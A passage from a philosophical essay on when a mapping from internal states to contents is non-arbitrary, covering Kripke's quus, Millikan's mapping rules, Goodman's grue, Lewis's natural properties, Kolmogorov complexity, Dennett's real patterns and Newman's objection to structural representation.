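| Correct states, first counter | 97 | 100 |
| Errors, first counter | 3 | 0 |
| Exceptions | 0 | 3 |
| Correct states, second counter | 97 | 94 |

The patched rule overfits, so on the second counter it is wrong about the three new faults and the three states that its clauses misdescribe.

The result would be different if the factory crossed the same three wires in every counter. The patched rule would then also score 100 on the second counter, and anyone could justify its clauses from the wiring diagram without testing any states. The clauses would still be exceptions to the plain rule, but they would no longer be ad hoc. This would not settle whether state 17 *meant* 46 items. There would be a good case that it did if the factory also crossed the wires to the display, so that the display showed "46" in state 17.

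The test does not set a limit on exceptions. A mapping that needs three exception clauses for 100 cases clearly still has a rule, and one that needs 100 is only a list, but there is no sharp line between them. The count also depends on vocabulary, because a language with one word for the whole patched pattern would need no exception clauses. Philosophers know this problem from the invented colour word "grue".

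### Holding for one reason

A rule can also hold in new cases by luck. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, imagines a particular shade of green that appears on meat when it carries a harmful bacterium. Someone eats meat of this shade, falls ill, and concludes that anything of that shade is poisonous. In leaves, the same shade is a sign of a toxin that plants produce against herbivores. Her rule gives the right answer for leaves without any change, but only by accident, because the bacterium has nothing to do with the toxin.

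Shea therefore sets a stricter standard for correlations that a system can exploit. For a vehicle in state *F* to carry exploitable information that something is in condition *G*, the probability of *G* given *F* must be higher than the probability of *G* alone throughout some region, or lower throughout it. This must also hold for a *univocal* reason, meaning the same reason across the region. The region can be small. For example, a facial expression might be a sign of a certain mood in only one teenager, and only during her adolescence.

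Tree rings meet this condition. Someone who has learned from a few trees that the number of rings equals the age in years can rightly conclude that a tree with 42 rings is 42 years old, even if she has never counted 42 rings before. The same yearly growth produced the rings in this tree and in the trees she learned from. By contrast, the green rule's success with leaves gives her no reason to trust it with mushrooms. We therefore need to know why a rule needed so few changes, as well as how many it needed.

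### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke used addition to illustrate the choice between errors and exceptions. He defined "quus", which gives the same result as plus if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. He then imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and is asked for 68 + 57. She answers 125. All her earlier sums fit both functions, and a sceptic suggests that she has always meant quus by "plus", so to go on as before she should answer 5.

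The same question applies to a machine that accepts two numbers from 0 to 99 and prints 5 if either is 57 or more, and their sum otherwise. If the machine is adding, it is right for 57 × 57 = 3,249 of the 10,000 possible pairs and wrong for the other 6,751. If it is computing quus, again a bent function, it is right every time.

But the clause in quus differs from the patches on the counter, because each patch covers one state, whereas this single clause covers 6,751 pairs, including any that nobody has tried. If someone settled on both rules after a few dozen trials, quus would need no further change, while plus would keep failing about two times in three. The uniformity test therefore favours quus for this machine. An engineer might still call the machine a broken adder, but she would need reasons beyond its results, such as what its manufacturer built it to do.

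Kripke's own example is harder because every number added so far is below 57. Addition and quaddition both fit those sums without modification, so the test can't distinguish them. Trying 68 + 57 would, but the sceptic could then replace 57 with a threshold larger than any number added so far. However many sums we check, some function other than addition will fit them all.

The sceptic wants to know which answer would be *correct*, given what she meant, rather than a prediction of what she will answer. Kripke rejects the natural reply that she meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125 all along. He objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and some regularly forget to carry. If a person's dispositions settled which function she was computing, someone who forgot to carry would never get a sum wrong, because she would be correctly computing a different function. This has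 the same effect as patching the counter. Kripke thinks machines are no easier. Gears slip and wires melt, and nothing in a machine's actual movements marks some of them as malfunctions. He thinks we classify them by what the designer intended.

Uniformity can thus rule out a bent rule once we reach a case where it bends. We must have some other reason to prefer plus to rules that bend only beyond the cases we have reached, and simplicity is an obvious candidate.

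### Millikan's mapping rules

Ruth Millikan's theory of content requires regular mappings. Her theory is a form of *teleosemantics*, the view that contents depend on biological functions, which depend on what helped an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce. Her favourite example is the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle between her dance and the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, explains that Millikan requires transformations of the vehicle to correspond one to one to transformations of what it represents. If the dance turns by 10 degrees, the direction it represents turns by 10 degrees too.

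Millikan wanted this to explain *productivity*, a representational system's capacity to represent things it has never represented before. Even if no bee has ever danced at 84 degrees to the vertical, such a dance would mean that there was nectar at 84 degrees to the sun. The general rule applies unchanged to the new case, as the uniformity test requires.

We can write the requirement as an equation. Let *I* be the mapping from vehicles to contents, *f* a transformation of the vehicles and *g* a transformation of the contents. Then for every vehicle *x*,

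*I*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*I*(*x*)).

For the counter under the plain rule, *f* could be "go to the next state" and *g* "add one item". Moving from state 16 to state 17 corresponds to going from 16 items to 17.

But the patched rule also satisfies the equation. Shea shows how to construct a suitable *g* for any one-to-one mapping *I* and any *f*. This *g* takes a content back to the vehicle that *I* pairs with it, transforms that vehicle by *f*, and then applies *I* to get a new content. For the patched counter, the *g* that corresponds to "go to the next state" takes 16 items to 46, and 46 items to 18. This is an odd thing to do to a quantity, but it is as much a mathematical function as adding one. Unless we limit which transformations may count as *g*, the requirement excludes no one-to-one mapping.

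Millikan acknowledged that such mappings can rest on functions "as bizarre, as gruelike, as you please". In *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2024) quotes her description of mathematical mapping relations as "infinitely numerous and ubiquitous", and explains that she brought in biological functions partly to narrow them down. Her critics doubted that she was entitled to use mapping rules at all. Shea credits Godfrey-Smith (1996) with the clearest statement of the complaint that these rules are too easy to come by. In *Teleosemantics and Productivity*, Martínez (2011) argues that a naturalist, who wants to account for content without assuming anything foreign to the natural sciences, cannot accept Millikan's use of mapping functions.

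The worry about arbitrariness is more serious for systems that can produce new representations. Bees have performed only finitely many dances, so infinitely many functions assign the same contents to all of those dances but different contents to an unperformed one, such as a dance at 84 degrees. A theorist who picks the smoothest function may be relying on her own taste rather than on a fact about bees. Kripke's sceptic could raise the same objection to interpreting someone's "+" as addition.

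Shea replies on Millikan's behalf that the mapping rule describes what the dances mean but does not determine it. He says their content is determined by the natural relation between dances and nectar that explains why the bees' behaviour succeeded in the past. He illustrates this with two imaginary codes in which the dancer signals the distance to the nectar by varying the number of waggles.

| Waggles | First code | Second code |
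|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

The first code follows a rule, dividing 300 metres by the number of waggles, while the second is a list. But if the bees watching the dance had always flown the distances in the second column, and had found nectar there often enough for the habit to benefit them, the list would give the correct contents on Millikan's theory. A mapping that looks gerrymandered may still be correct if the animals actually respond that way. In their defence of teleosemantics, Mann and Pain rely on a related distinction between mapping relations that functions define and mere covariance.

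When a bee waggles six times, the rule gives 50 metres, but the list has no sixth entry, and the first five don't help us write one. Shea traces this difference to how the bees work. If a single mechanism treats all the dances systematically, natural selection favoured that mechanism, and its function extends to dances that have never occurred. If the bees instead had five separate habits, each with its own history of success, the functions of those habits would not extend to new dances.

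Appealing to mechanism partly answers the critics. Biologists can investigate whether a bee's nervous system handles a dance at 84 degrees by the same process as one at 83, and the answer does not depend on which function a philosopher finds elegant. But a mechanism includes its own defects, as Kripke's remarks on machines imply. The crossed wires are as much a part of the counter as the good ones, so the mechanism alone cannot show which wires are faulty. Past success can, as long as the faults have affected it, but it cannot distinguish between two rules that differ only about dances no bee has danced. Millikan's defenders therefore need the mechanism to extend the rule to new cases and the history of past success to identify the faults.

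### When context changes the content

A vehicle can mean different things on different occasions without any exception to the mapping rule. Suppose we fit a working counter with a switch marked "singles" and "dozens". State 5 means 5 items when the switch is set to singles and 60 when it is set to dozens. The same rule covers both settings, since the number of items is the number of the state times *k*, where *k* is 1 for singles and 12 for dozens. We can find *k* by checking the switch before we look at the tray.

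Nervous systems contain signals that seem to have more than one content in this orderly way. Shea discusses *corollary discharge*, in which a command to the muscles also goes to other parts of the nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* makes a balancing movement when it senses pressure at its front end. This reflex would get in the way whenever the worm pushed itself forward, so the signal that drives forward movement also cancels the reflex. The signal means something like "move forward" to the motor system and "the animal is about to move forward" to the mechanism behind the reflex. (Shea mentions another reading, on which the second content is also an instruction to stay inactive.) The content depends on which part of the worm receives the signal, and an anatomist can trace the connections without deciding what the signal means.

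Some mappings only appear to change from case to case. People, infants and many other animals have a rough sense of number, which psychologists call the analogue magnitude system. They can tell 5 things from 10 more easily than 5 from 6 or 15 from 20, because their accuracy depends on the ratio between the quantities. The system works for objects, tones, taps and flashes of light, and there is evidence that a single register in the parietal cortex records the number in each case. One could say that activity in this register represents a number of objects when someone is looking at an array and a number of tones when she is listening.

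Shea imagines people paid to report numbers in two ways. After seeing an array they press a button that many times, and after hearing a series of tones they move a slider. Since they don't mix up the two tasks, some part of the brain other than the number register must register whether the items were seen or heard. Shea argues that the number register always represents how many items there were, and that the other register represents what kind of items they were. This explains more than a mapping that switches contents with the task, including how people can judge whether they heard more tones than they saw objects, which is easy if both counts are in a common code. The mapping also extends to new numbers. Even if nobody encountered seven items during training, the level of activity that goes with seven would still mean seven, because it belongs to the same systematic relationship as the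 other levels.

The faulty counter always makes the same three mistakes, so three extra clauses are enough to patch the mapping. But a noisy register may respond a little differently each time seven items appear. Making all its states come out true would require clauses for particular occasions, and the list would grow with every trial.

Shea reaches a similar conclusion about the prefrontal cortex, a less specialised area at the front of the brain. In an experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues, monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue on the screen indicated whether they had to judge which colour was more common or whether most dots were moving left or right. They answered by looking at one of two circles. The recordings and modelling suggest that one network of neurons gathered evidence about both colour and motion on every trial, and that the cue determined which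 of the two drove the choice. On a colour trial, the activity that went with leftward motion was still present but had little or no effect on the choice.

In Shea's simplified model of this network, the processing varies with the task, but what each component represents stays the same. One component always represents both the majority colour and the main direction of motion, and another represents which of the two will earn the monkey juice. Shea rejects the reading that the network represents only colour on colour trials and only motion on motion trials, because it overlooks how the same activity makes a difference when the task changes.

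He also considers treating the whole combination as a single vehicle. This would give eight vehicles, one for each combination of two tasks, two colours and two directions, each leading to its own eye movement. A table of these vehicles would predict the choices correctly, but it would hide the fact that the monkey follows only two rules, to go by colour on one task and by motion on the other. If the experimenters added a third task, about whether most of the dots were large or small, the table would grow from eight entries to 24, while the number of rules would grow from two to three.

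Contents can stay fixed across cases and still be partly indeterminate. Shea grants that the activity he associates with red could mean that most of the dots are red, or that the colour in the middle of the screen is predominantly red. Both readings apply to every trial without exceptions, so uniformity is no reason to prefer one over the other. He thinks this much indeterminacy is the right result.

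### Conditions on a context variable

Anyone can disguise an exception as a context. We could define a variable that has the value "special" in the counter's states 17, 46 and 82 and "normal" in all the others, and then announce that content depends on context. The cases above suggest four conditions that a variable should meet before a mapping may depend on it:

- An investigator can find out its value without first knowing which content would make the vehicle come out true.
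- Each of its values fixes the contents of a whole range of vehicles by a rule, including vehicles that have not occurred yet.
- It makes a difference inside the system, either because some state registers it or because it is a fact about where a signal goes.
- A mapping that keeps the contents fixed, and treats the context as something that another vehicle represents, does not explain the system's behaviour as well.

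The variable "special" fails the first condition if we identify it only by the errors we use it to excuse. A mechanic could identify it independently by opening the case and finding the crossed wires, but it would still fail the second condition, because each crossed wire determines the content of only one state. In the earlier example of the dials and the Dow Jones index, the clauses about Monday and Thursday fail for a different reason. Nothing in the gears depends on the day of the week, even though we can learn the day independently from a calendar.

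The fourth condition is the most demanding, and both of Shea's cases from the brain fail it. Even the switch on the counter may fail, because state 5 could always mean five units, with the switch representing the size of a unit. This would be the better account if, for example, a later part of the device compared the raw counts from different trays. The case for two contents is stronger for the worm's signal, since it reaches two mechanisms that use it differently and no separate vehicle represents the context.

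These conditions matter for language models too. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) say that if the direction representing truth reverses when the subject matter changes, that counts as a different decoding scheme. Such a reversal need not be arbitrary if an investigator can identify the subject independently and the model's own processing depends on it. But the number of subjects would also matter. Two broad subjects would give two rules, each of which we could test on new sentences, whereas if every few sentences needed a subject of their own, the context variable would again amount to a list of exceptions.

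## What makes one mapping simpler or more natural than another?

The number of exceptions in a mapping depends on the language used to state it. The patched rule for the counter with three crossed wires needed three extra clauses, but a new word can remove them. Let the "bent count" of a tray be 17 if it holds 46 items, 46 if it holds 82, 82 if it holds 17, and otherwise the number of items. The patched rule then reads "state *n* means that the bent count is *n*", with no exceptions. Stated in bent counts, the plain rule has three exceptions, since state 17 means a bent count of 82, state 46 a bent count of 17, and state 82 a bent count of 46. Anyone who judges mappings by counting exceptions therefore needs a reason to describe trays by items rather than bent counts.

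### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about predictions in the 1950s. He invented the word "grue". *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of university course notes, defines an object as grue if it is green and has been observed before now, or if it is blue and has not. Every emerald observed so far is green, and therefore also grue. If instances support a generalisation, these emeralds support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But if all emeralds are grue, the next new emerald will be blue.

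The form of their definitions cannot show whether "green" or "grue" is the more natural word, because the definitions are symmetrical. One could object that "grue" depends on whether an emerald has been observed, while "green" does not. *What is the New Riddle of Induction?* explains how Goodman could answer with a second invented word, "bleen". An object is bleen if it is blue and someone has observed it before now, or if it is green and nobody has. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if observed before now, and otherwise bleen", so to her, "green" is the word that depends on observation.

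Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. He preferred "green" because people have used it in many more past predictions than "grue". This gives the right result for emeralds, but if we tested mappings this way, whether an assignment of content was arbitrary would depend partly on the history of our vocabulary. If a unit in a neural network responded to a property that nobody had named, we would have no record of past predictions to consult.

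### Natural properties

David Lewis looked for the difference in the properties themselves. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he held that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that things sharing them are objectively alike. Physicists look for the most natural properties, such as charge. Green is less natural than charge but more natural than grue.

One of Lewis's reasons came from the laws of nature, which he took to be the regularities in the true theory that best combines simplicity with information. Any theory can be made simple if we may choose any vocabulary. Let *F* be a word that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. We can then replace the whole theory with "everything is *F*". To prevent this, he proposed comparing theories only after stating them in words for perfectly natural properties.

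The remaining properties are natural to different degrees. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis ranked them by the length of the chain of definitions connecting them to the perfectly natural ones. Williams, in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2011), offers a toy measure that counts the connectives, such as "and" and "not", in a property's shortest definition. If positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, then the property of having both takes one connective. The definition of a cat would be far longer.

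Lewis applied this ranking to content because too many interpretations fit the facts about what we say. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, gives an example in which "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "the Taj Mahal" refers to Billy. Each of these two is the *image* of the other, and everything else is its own image. "Runs" applies to the images of the things that run. If Billy runs, the Taj Mahal falls under "runs", so the sentence "Billy runs" is still true. With the same adjustment to every other predicate, every sentence keeps its truth value. If an interpretation only had to make the right sentences true, nothing would make "Billy" refer to Billy rather than the Taj Mahal.

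On Lewis's proposal, the swapped interpretation is worse because its contents are less natural. To define the new "runs", we have to define running and then add the swap. If the shortest definition of running takes *n* symbols, our only definition of the new property takes at least *n* + 1.

Lewis made a similar argument about thoughts. He assigned beliefs and desires partly by *fit*, which requires that people's states cause the behaviour that would serve their desires if their beliefs were true. But an interpreter can compensate for one perverse assignment with another. If a man looks after his health, we could say that he wants a long life. We could also say that he wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks, and then adjust the beliefs we assign him until his behaviour makes sense. Lewis thought that a correct interpretation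 must also be *charitable*, which means giving people attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived their life. He held that a charitable interpretation would include the more natural desire.

Lewis treated plus and quus in the same way. Adding is doing the same thing with large numbers as with small ones, whereas quadding is "worse by a disjunction". People can intend to quadd, for example by explicitly deciding to do it to tease philosophers, but without some such fact in favour of quaddition, addition wins by default. Lewis's answer to the sceptic who asks what positive fact about a person makes her mean plus is therefore that she doesn't need one. A machine that prints 5 whenever an input reaches 57 still need not count as an adder, because it provides plenty of evidence for quus and Lewis allowed fit to outweigh naturalness. He did not say how to weigh one against the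 other.

Lewis thought that the preference for natural contents is part of what it is to have a content, rather than a discovery about human psychology. He argued for this by elimination. Our words and thoughts have fairly definite contents, he reasoned, but fit alone would leave them very indefinite, so there must be a further constraint. A critic can therefore deny that fit leaves so much open, or propose a different constraint.

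### Reference magnetism

*Reference magnetism* is the view that a word's meaning depends partly on how people use the word and partly on how natural the candidate meanings are. Natural properties are said to attract words as magnets attract iron. Many credit Lewis with this view, but Schwarz argues in *Against magnetism* (2014) that there is no evidence Lewis ever held it.

*Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, an earlier draft by Schwarz (2006), sets out the case in detail. Lewis's theory of language starts from conventions about whole sentences. "It's raining" means that it is raining because English speakers try to say it only when it is raining, and expect the same of others. Lewis had developed most of this theory before he believed in natural properties. The passages that sound like magnetism come from his replies to Putnam, where he said he was discussing the problem on Putnam's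 terms. Other scholars disagree. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz responds to two who claim to have decisive evidence that Lewis meant what he wrote.

Schwarz also objects to the view itself because it would give words secret meanings. Suppose someone introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Being a member of the administration is a much more natural property than the disjunction, so on this view "poiu" might mean only "member of the Bush administration" without any of its users knowing. Schwarz thinks a community's words cannot have meanings hidden from the whole community. This objection is weaker for brain states, because a rat has no intentions about what its place cells stand for, and neuroscientists expect to discover contents nobody knew about.

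Lewis assigned a system of beliefs and desires to a person's entire brain state. He took no position on whether the brain contains anything like separate words, so he gave no rule for assigning content to a single firing pattern. A researcher who uses naturalness to interpret a single pattern is extending his idea.

Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that naturalness does affect meaning in Lewis's theory, but only indirectly. Naturalness helps determine which beliefs are reasonable. A charitable interpreter considers what is reasonable when attributing beliefs to people, and those beliefs help determine what their sentences mean. On this view, "meaning is use plus naturalness" is a useful rule of thumb that can fail in unusual cases.

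Weatherson also doubts that a single kind of naturalness can fill every role Lewis gave it. In physics and the laws of nature, natural properties must make things objectively alike. To solve Goodman's puzzle, we need properties that we may reasonably extend from observed cases to new ones without special evidence. A property can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. Colours, for example, are easy to extend to new cases but matter little to fundamental physics. Being an electron matters a great deal to physics, but someone who did not know this would have no obvious right to generalise from one electron to the next. Weatherson argues that Lewis's theory of content needs the kind of naturalness that guides reasonable prediction.

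If he is right, a list of fundamental properties would not settle which mappings are natural. Weatherson mentions several accounts of what might settle it, including one that appeals to how human beings generalise. On that account, a test for naturalness would partly measure the habits of the people who apply it. But he insists that we need some such distinction. If grue were as good a basis for prediction as green, and we could invent similar words for every other colour, then we could infer nothing about the colour of the next emerald from the ones we have seen.

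### When naturalness favours numbers

Williams grants Lewis nearly everything he needs but argues that naturalness can still favour the wrong interpretation. The swapped interpretation of "Billy" had to be more complex than the ordinary one because it was built from it. Williams instead uses a method from logic, developed by Leon Henkin, that constructs an interpretation from scratch. For example, a theory might claim only that something is a dog and something is not. We name the first thing "Fido" and the second "Betsy", let "Fido" refer to the number 0 and "Betsy" to the number 1, and let "dog" apply only to 0. This interpretation makes both claims true, but they are now about numbers.

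The same method works for any consistent theory. Williams applies it to everything a community regards as too obvious to question, assuming that all of it could be true in a world with finitely many things. For each predicate, we can list the numbers it applies to. Suppose the complete list takes *m* connectives. *m* is huge, but it does not depend on what matter consists of.

The length of the ordinary interpretation depends on how many layers of structure the physical world has, because Lewis requires us to define "human" and "table" in the terms of fundamental physics. A world could be just like ours from the quarks up, except that its quarks have smaller parts, which have smaller parts again. Each extra layer would lengthen the definition of "human". With enough layers, the ordinary interpretation would need more than *m* connectives, and the interpretation about numbers would count as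 simpler. People in that world would talk and act exactly as we do, but by this criterion they would be talking about numbers. Williams calls such worlds *Pythagorean*. He adds that we have no idea whether ours is one of them, because nobody knows which interpretation is longer.

Weatherson replies that we also have to make sense of what listeners do. In his example, O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", and Daniels walks to the fridge. Walking there is reasonable if Daniels has learned where the beer is, but not if he has learned a fact about arithmetic. The reply works against the interpretation about numbers because it requires an interpretation to do more than make sentences true. Williams directed his argument at a version of Lewis's view that requires only true sentences and natural contents, and he left open whether the argument also applies to Lewis's theory of conventions.

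He also points out that a defender of naturalness could reject the assumption that perfectly natural properties exist only at the bottom level of physics. If being human were natural in its own right, extra layers beneath the quarks would not lengthen its definition. Scientists who study representation in effect reject this assumption. A neuroscientist compares hypotheses about place cells in terms of distance and direction, without asking how long the definition of "distance from the wall" would be in the language of particle physics. But then her measure of simplicity depends on which terms she treats as basic, and she needs a reason for that choice.

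### Description length

Computer scientists also measure simplicity by length, but in the symbols of a fixed code. The *description length* of a mapping is the number of bits needed to state it in a fixed language. One bit settles a choice between two options, so a choice among 100 takes log<sub>2</sub> 100 bits, or about 6.64. For the 100-state counter, the figures are as follows:

| Description | Calculation | Bits |
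|---|---|---|
| Table that may assign any number to any state | 100 × log<sub>2</sub> 100 | 664 |
| Table that uses each number once | log<sub>2</sub> (100!) | 525 |
| Three deviations from the plain rule | 3 × 2 × log<sub>2</sub> 100 | 40 |

The plain rule takes a small number of bits, which depends on the language. Specifying a deviation takes two choices among 100, one for the state and one for the number of items. Three deviations therefore add about 40 bits, far fewer than a full table needs. Fifty deviations would add 664 bits, as many as the table takes, so a rule with that many exceptions is no longer worth having.

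The 40 bits are the same whether we file the deviations as exceptions or as errors, because a full account of the counter has to mention the three crossed wires somewhere. Statisticians have a standard formula for such totals. By the principle of *minimum description length*, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best hypothesis *H* for some data *D* is the one with the smallest value of

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*),

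where *L*(*H*) is the length of the hypothesis and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the length of whatever we must add to recover the data from it. Patching the rule moves 40 bits from the second term to the first and leaves the sum unchanged.

We can't break the tie by mapping length alone, because the shortest mapping would be something like "every state means that the tray is empty", which is almost always wrong. So description length ranks the plain and patched rules far above an arbitrary table, but we can't use it to decide whether state 17 misrepresents a tray of 46 items or represents it correctly.

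More data can break the tie. Suppose the factory crosses three different wires in a second counter, and one mapping must cover both counters. The plain rule needs 40 bits to list its errors on each counter, or 80 in total. The patched rule needs 40 bits for its clauses, none for errors on the first counter, and 80 for its six errors on the second, or 120 in total. If the factory had crossed the same wires in both counters, the patched rule would need only 40 bits, compared with 80 for the plain rule, though that alone would not show that state 17 means 46 items.

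### The invariance theorem

All these figures depend on the language used. In a language with a short word for "bent count", the patched rule would not need the extra 40 bits. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a partial solution to this problem. Let *U* be a universal machine, one that can run any program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *x*, written *K*<sub>*U*</sub>(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes *U* print *x* and stop. A mapping also has a Kolmogorov complexity, because we can write out its table as a string.

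The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of machine can matter. For any two universal machines *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|*K*<sub>*U*</sub>(*x*) − *K*<sub>*V*</sub>(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

This is because the shortest program that makes *V* print *x* also runs on *U* if we first give *U* an interpreter, a program that makes it behave like *V*. The interpreter adds the same length for every *x*. An interpreter that makes *V* behave like *U* gives the other half of the inequality. So if one string is more complex than another by over 2*c* bits on *U*, it is also more complex on *V*. People who describe the world in grue-like terms can disagree with us about which of two descriptions is simpler, but only when the difference is at most 2*c* bits.

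But *c* may be large. An interpreter for a practical programming language can take many thousands of bits, while the plain and patched rules differ by 40 bits. We can even design a machine to make a chosen mapping simple. Suppose a machine *V* prints the patched table when its program is the single digit 1. When a program begins with 0, *V* ignores the 0 and runs the rest as *U* would. *V* is universal and needs at most one more bit than *U* for any string, but the patched table has a complexity of one bit on *V*, so no mapping is simpler on that machine.

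The choice of language can therefore decide the result for short descriptions, but it matters less as the data grow. If the factory made a thousand counters, each with three different wires crossed, the faults would take about 40,000 bits to list. A vocabulary contrived to make all thousand look regular would need definitions that contained all those faults. Applying one mapping to many cases, as in the uniformity test, therefore makes the verdict more robust.

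Another practical drawback of Kolmogorov complexity is that no program can compute it for every string. A compression program can show that a mapping has a description of at most a certain length, but a shorter one may exist even if the program doesn't find it. The measure also leaves out how long a program runs, so decoding with a mapping that has a short description may still take a long time.

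Lewis's degrees of naturalness are also a kind of description length, and Williams notes that Kolmogorov complexity could replace the count of connectives as the measure. Lewis thought that the world determines the right language for the description, while the invariance theorem makes the choice of language unimportant when there is enough data. Neither idea helps much with a small device for which several vocabularies seem equally reasonable.

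### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a pattern in data is real if the data can be compressed, meaning that some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit record, whether or not anyone has found that description. He illustrated this with pictures made of ten rows of 90 dots, in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with different amounts of random noise added.

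A full record of one picture takes 900 bits. If nine of the dots are wrong, we can describe the blocks in a few bits and identify the nine exceptions in about 70 more. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the exceptions take about 725 bits, so the description is still shorter than the full record. If half are wrong, the description is no shorter, and there is no longer a pattern. A pattern can therefore be real even when much of the data departs from it.

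Dennett was mainly interested in beliefs. We predict what people will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, which is far simpler than tracking every particle in their bodies. He concluded that beliefs are real patterns in behaviour. He accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same data, one simpler but with more errors than the other, and that there might be no further fact about which was right, so the tie between the plain and patched rules would not have troubled him.

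A serious objection is that systems with different insides can produce the same pattern of behaviour. Blockhead, whose brain is a vast set of spreadsheets, behaves like an ordinary person, so any description that compresses the person's behaviour compresses Blockhead's equally well. By Dennett's criterion, either both have beliefs or neither does. Ned Block, who devised the original example, concluded that behaviour alone can't show whether something is intelligent. This is a particular problem for claims about internal states, because we might predict that Blockhead will take an umbrella by attributing to him the belief that it will rain, even if no part of the spreadsheets stands for rain.

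Dennett replied that nobody could build such examples. A table that covered a lifetime of conversation would need more entries than there are particles in the universe, so anything that behaves as we do must produce its behaviour more compactly. His argument is reasonable for people, but it doesn't help with small systems. A 16-row table can reproduce everything the three-dial machine does, and an observer who sees only the inputs and outputs can't tell whether there are gears or a table inside.

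## Does matching structure make a mapping non-arbitrary?

The clockwise reading of the dial machine is short to state because neighbouring positions on the dial stand for neighbouring numbers. Many philosophers think this kind of match matters in its own right. They call a mapping a *structural correspondence* if relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the things represented, as distances on a road map mirror distances on the ground. A gerrymandered mapping usually doesn't preserve these relations, so requiring a match seems like a good way to exclude it.

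### Four wires and four cities

Suppose a device has four wires, at 1, 2, 3 and 4 volts, and we map them in that order to Cairo, Rome, Paris and Oslo, which run from south to north. One wire then has a higher voltage than another if and only if its city is further north. Let *V* be the relation "has a higher voltage than", *H* the relation "is further north than", and *f* the mapping. For any two vehicles *v*<sub>*i*</sub> and *v*<sub>*j*</sub>,

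*V*(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>, *v*<sub>*j*</sub>) ↔ *H*(*f*(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>), *f*(*v*<sub>*j*</sub>)).

Shea uses this condition to define a structural correspondence. The mapping is an *isomorphism* if it also pairs wires and cities one to one. A *homomorphism* allows two vehicles to share a content. If we add a spare wire at 4 volts and map it to Oslo as well, the condition still holds, but the mapping is no longer an isomorphism.

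Only one of the 24 one-to-one mappings from the four wires to the four cities puts the voltages in the same order as the latitudes. If we assign the cities alphabetically instead (Cairo, Oslo, Paris, Rome), the voltages put Paris and Rome north of Oslo, and Rome north of Paris, so three of the six comparisons are wrong.

A mapping that preserves relations is useful because we can examine the vehicles to learn about what they represent. Someone without an atlas could find out whether Paris is north of Rome by measuring two wires. Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, gave this as the main reason for being interested in shared structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives the example of a doctor who studies an X-ray to learn about a patient's bones.

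Robert Cummins has used the same idea to explain mental content, as have Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. O'Brien and Opie speak of *second-order resemblance*, in which only the pattern of relations has to match. The ordering of the wires by voltage matches the ordering of the cities by latitude, even though wires and voltages don't resemble cities and latitudes. If this likeness fixes content, nobody has to stipulate what the wires stand for. Artiga (2026) lists about a dozen defenders of this approach and quotes Piccinini's remark that there is "an emerging consensus" in favour of a structural account of representation in cognitive science.

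### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman found a problem with bare structure long before anyone applied it to brains. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had claimed that we can know the structure of the unperceived parts of the world and nothing else about them. His argument has four steps:

1. Russell's claim amounts to "there is some relation *R* under which unperceived events have the structure *W*", and it leaves open what *R* is.
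2. By Russell's own definition, any set of pairs of things counts as a relation between them.
3. Take any collection with as many members as *W* has places, and assign its members to those places however you like. Let *R* hold between two members whenever *W* connects their places.
4. The collection now has the structure *W* under *R*. Russell's claim is therefore true of every collection of the right size, and tells us only how many things there are.

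The same construction works for any scrambled mapping of the wires. Suppose we map the wires at 1, 2, 3 and 4 volts to Paris, Oslo, Cairo and Rome. Voltage no longer mirrors latitude, but we can say that one wire *outranks* another if its city is further north. From highest to lowest, the wires then rank 2, 1, 4 and 3 volts, which exactly matches the north-to-south order of their cities.

Four wires form 16 ordered pairs, counting each wire paired with itself. A relation among the wires is a set of these pairs, so there are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 relations. Exactly 24 of them put the wires in a single line from first to last, one for each of the 24 mappings. So if any relation among the wires counts, requiring matching structure rules out none of the 24 mappings. It rules out only cases where the numbers differ, such as three wires and four cities. Millikan's requirement on transformations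 and Putnam's requirement on the states of a rock were too easy to meet for a similar reason.

Newman's argument counts against dismissing "outranks" as a fake relation while accepting voltage as a real one. He took four objects, *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and a relation that holds between *a* and each of the others but between no other pairs. If we define the relation by listing those pairs, it is "fictitious" in his sense. However, "denoted by letters of different alphabets" picks out the same pairs and is not just a list. We could do the same for the wires by tying a city's name to each one. Russell would then have to say that some real relations are important and others trivial, and Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they connect.

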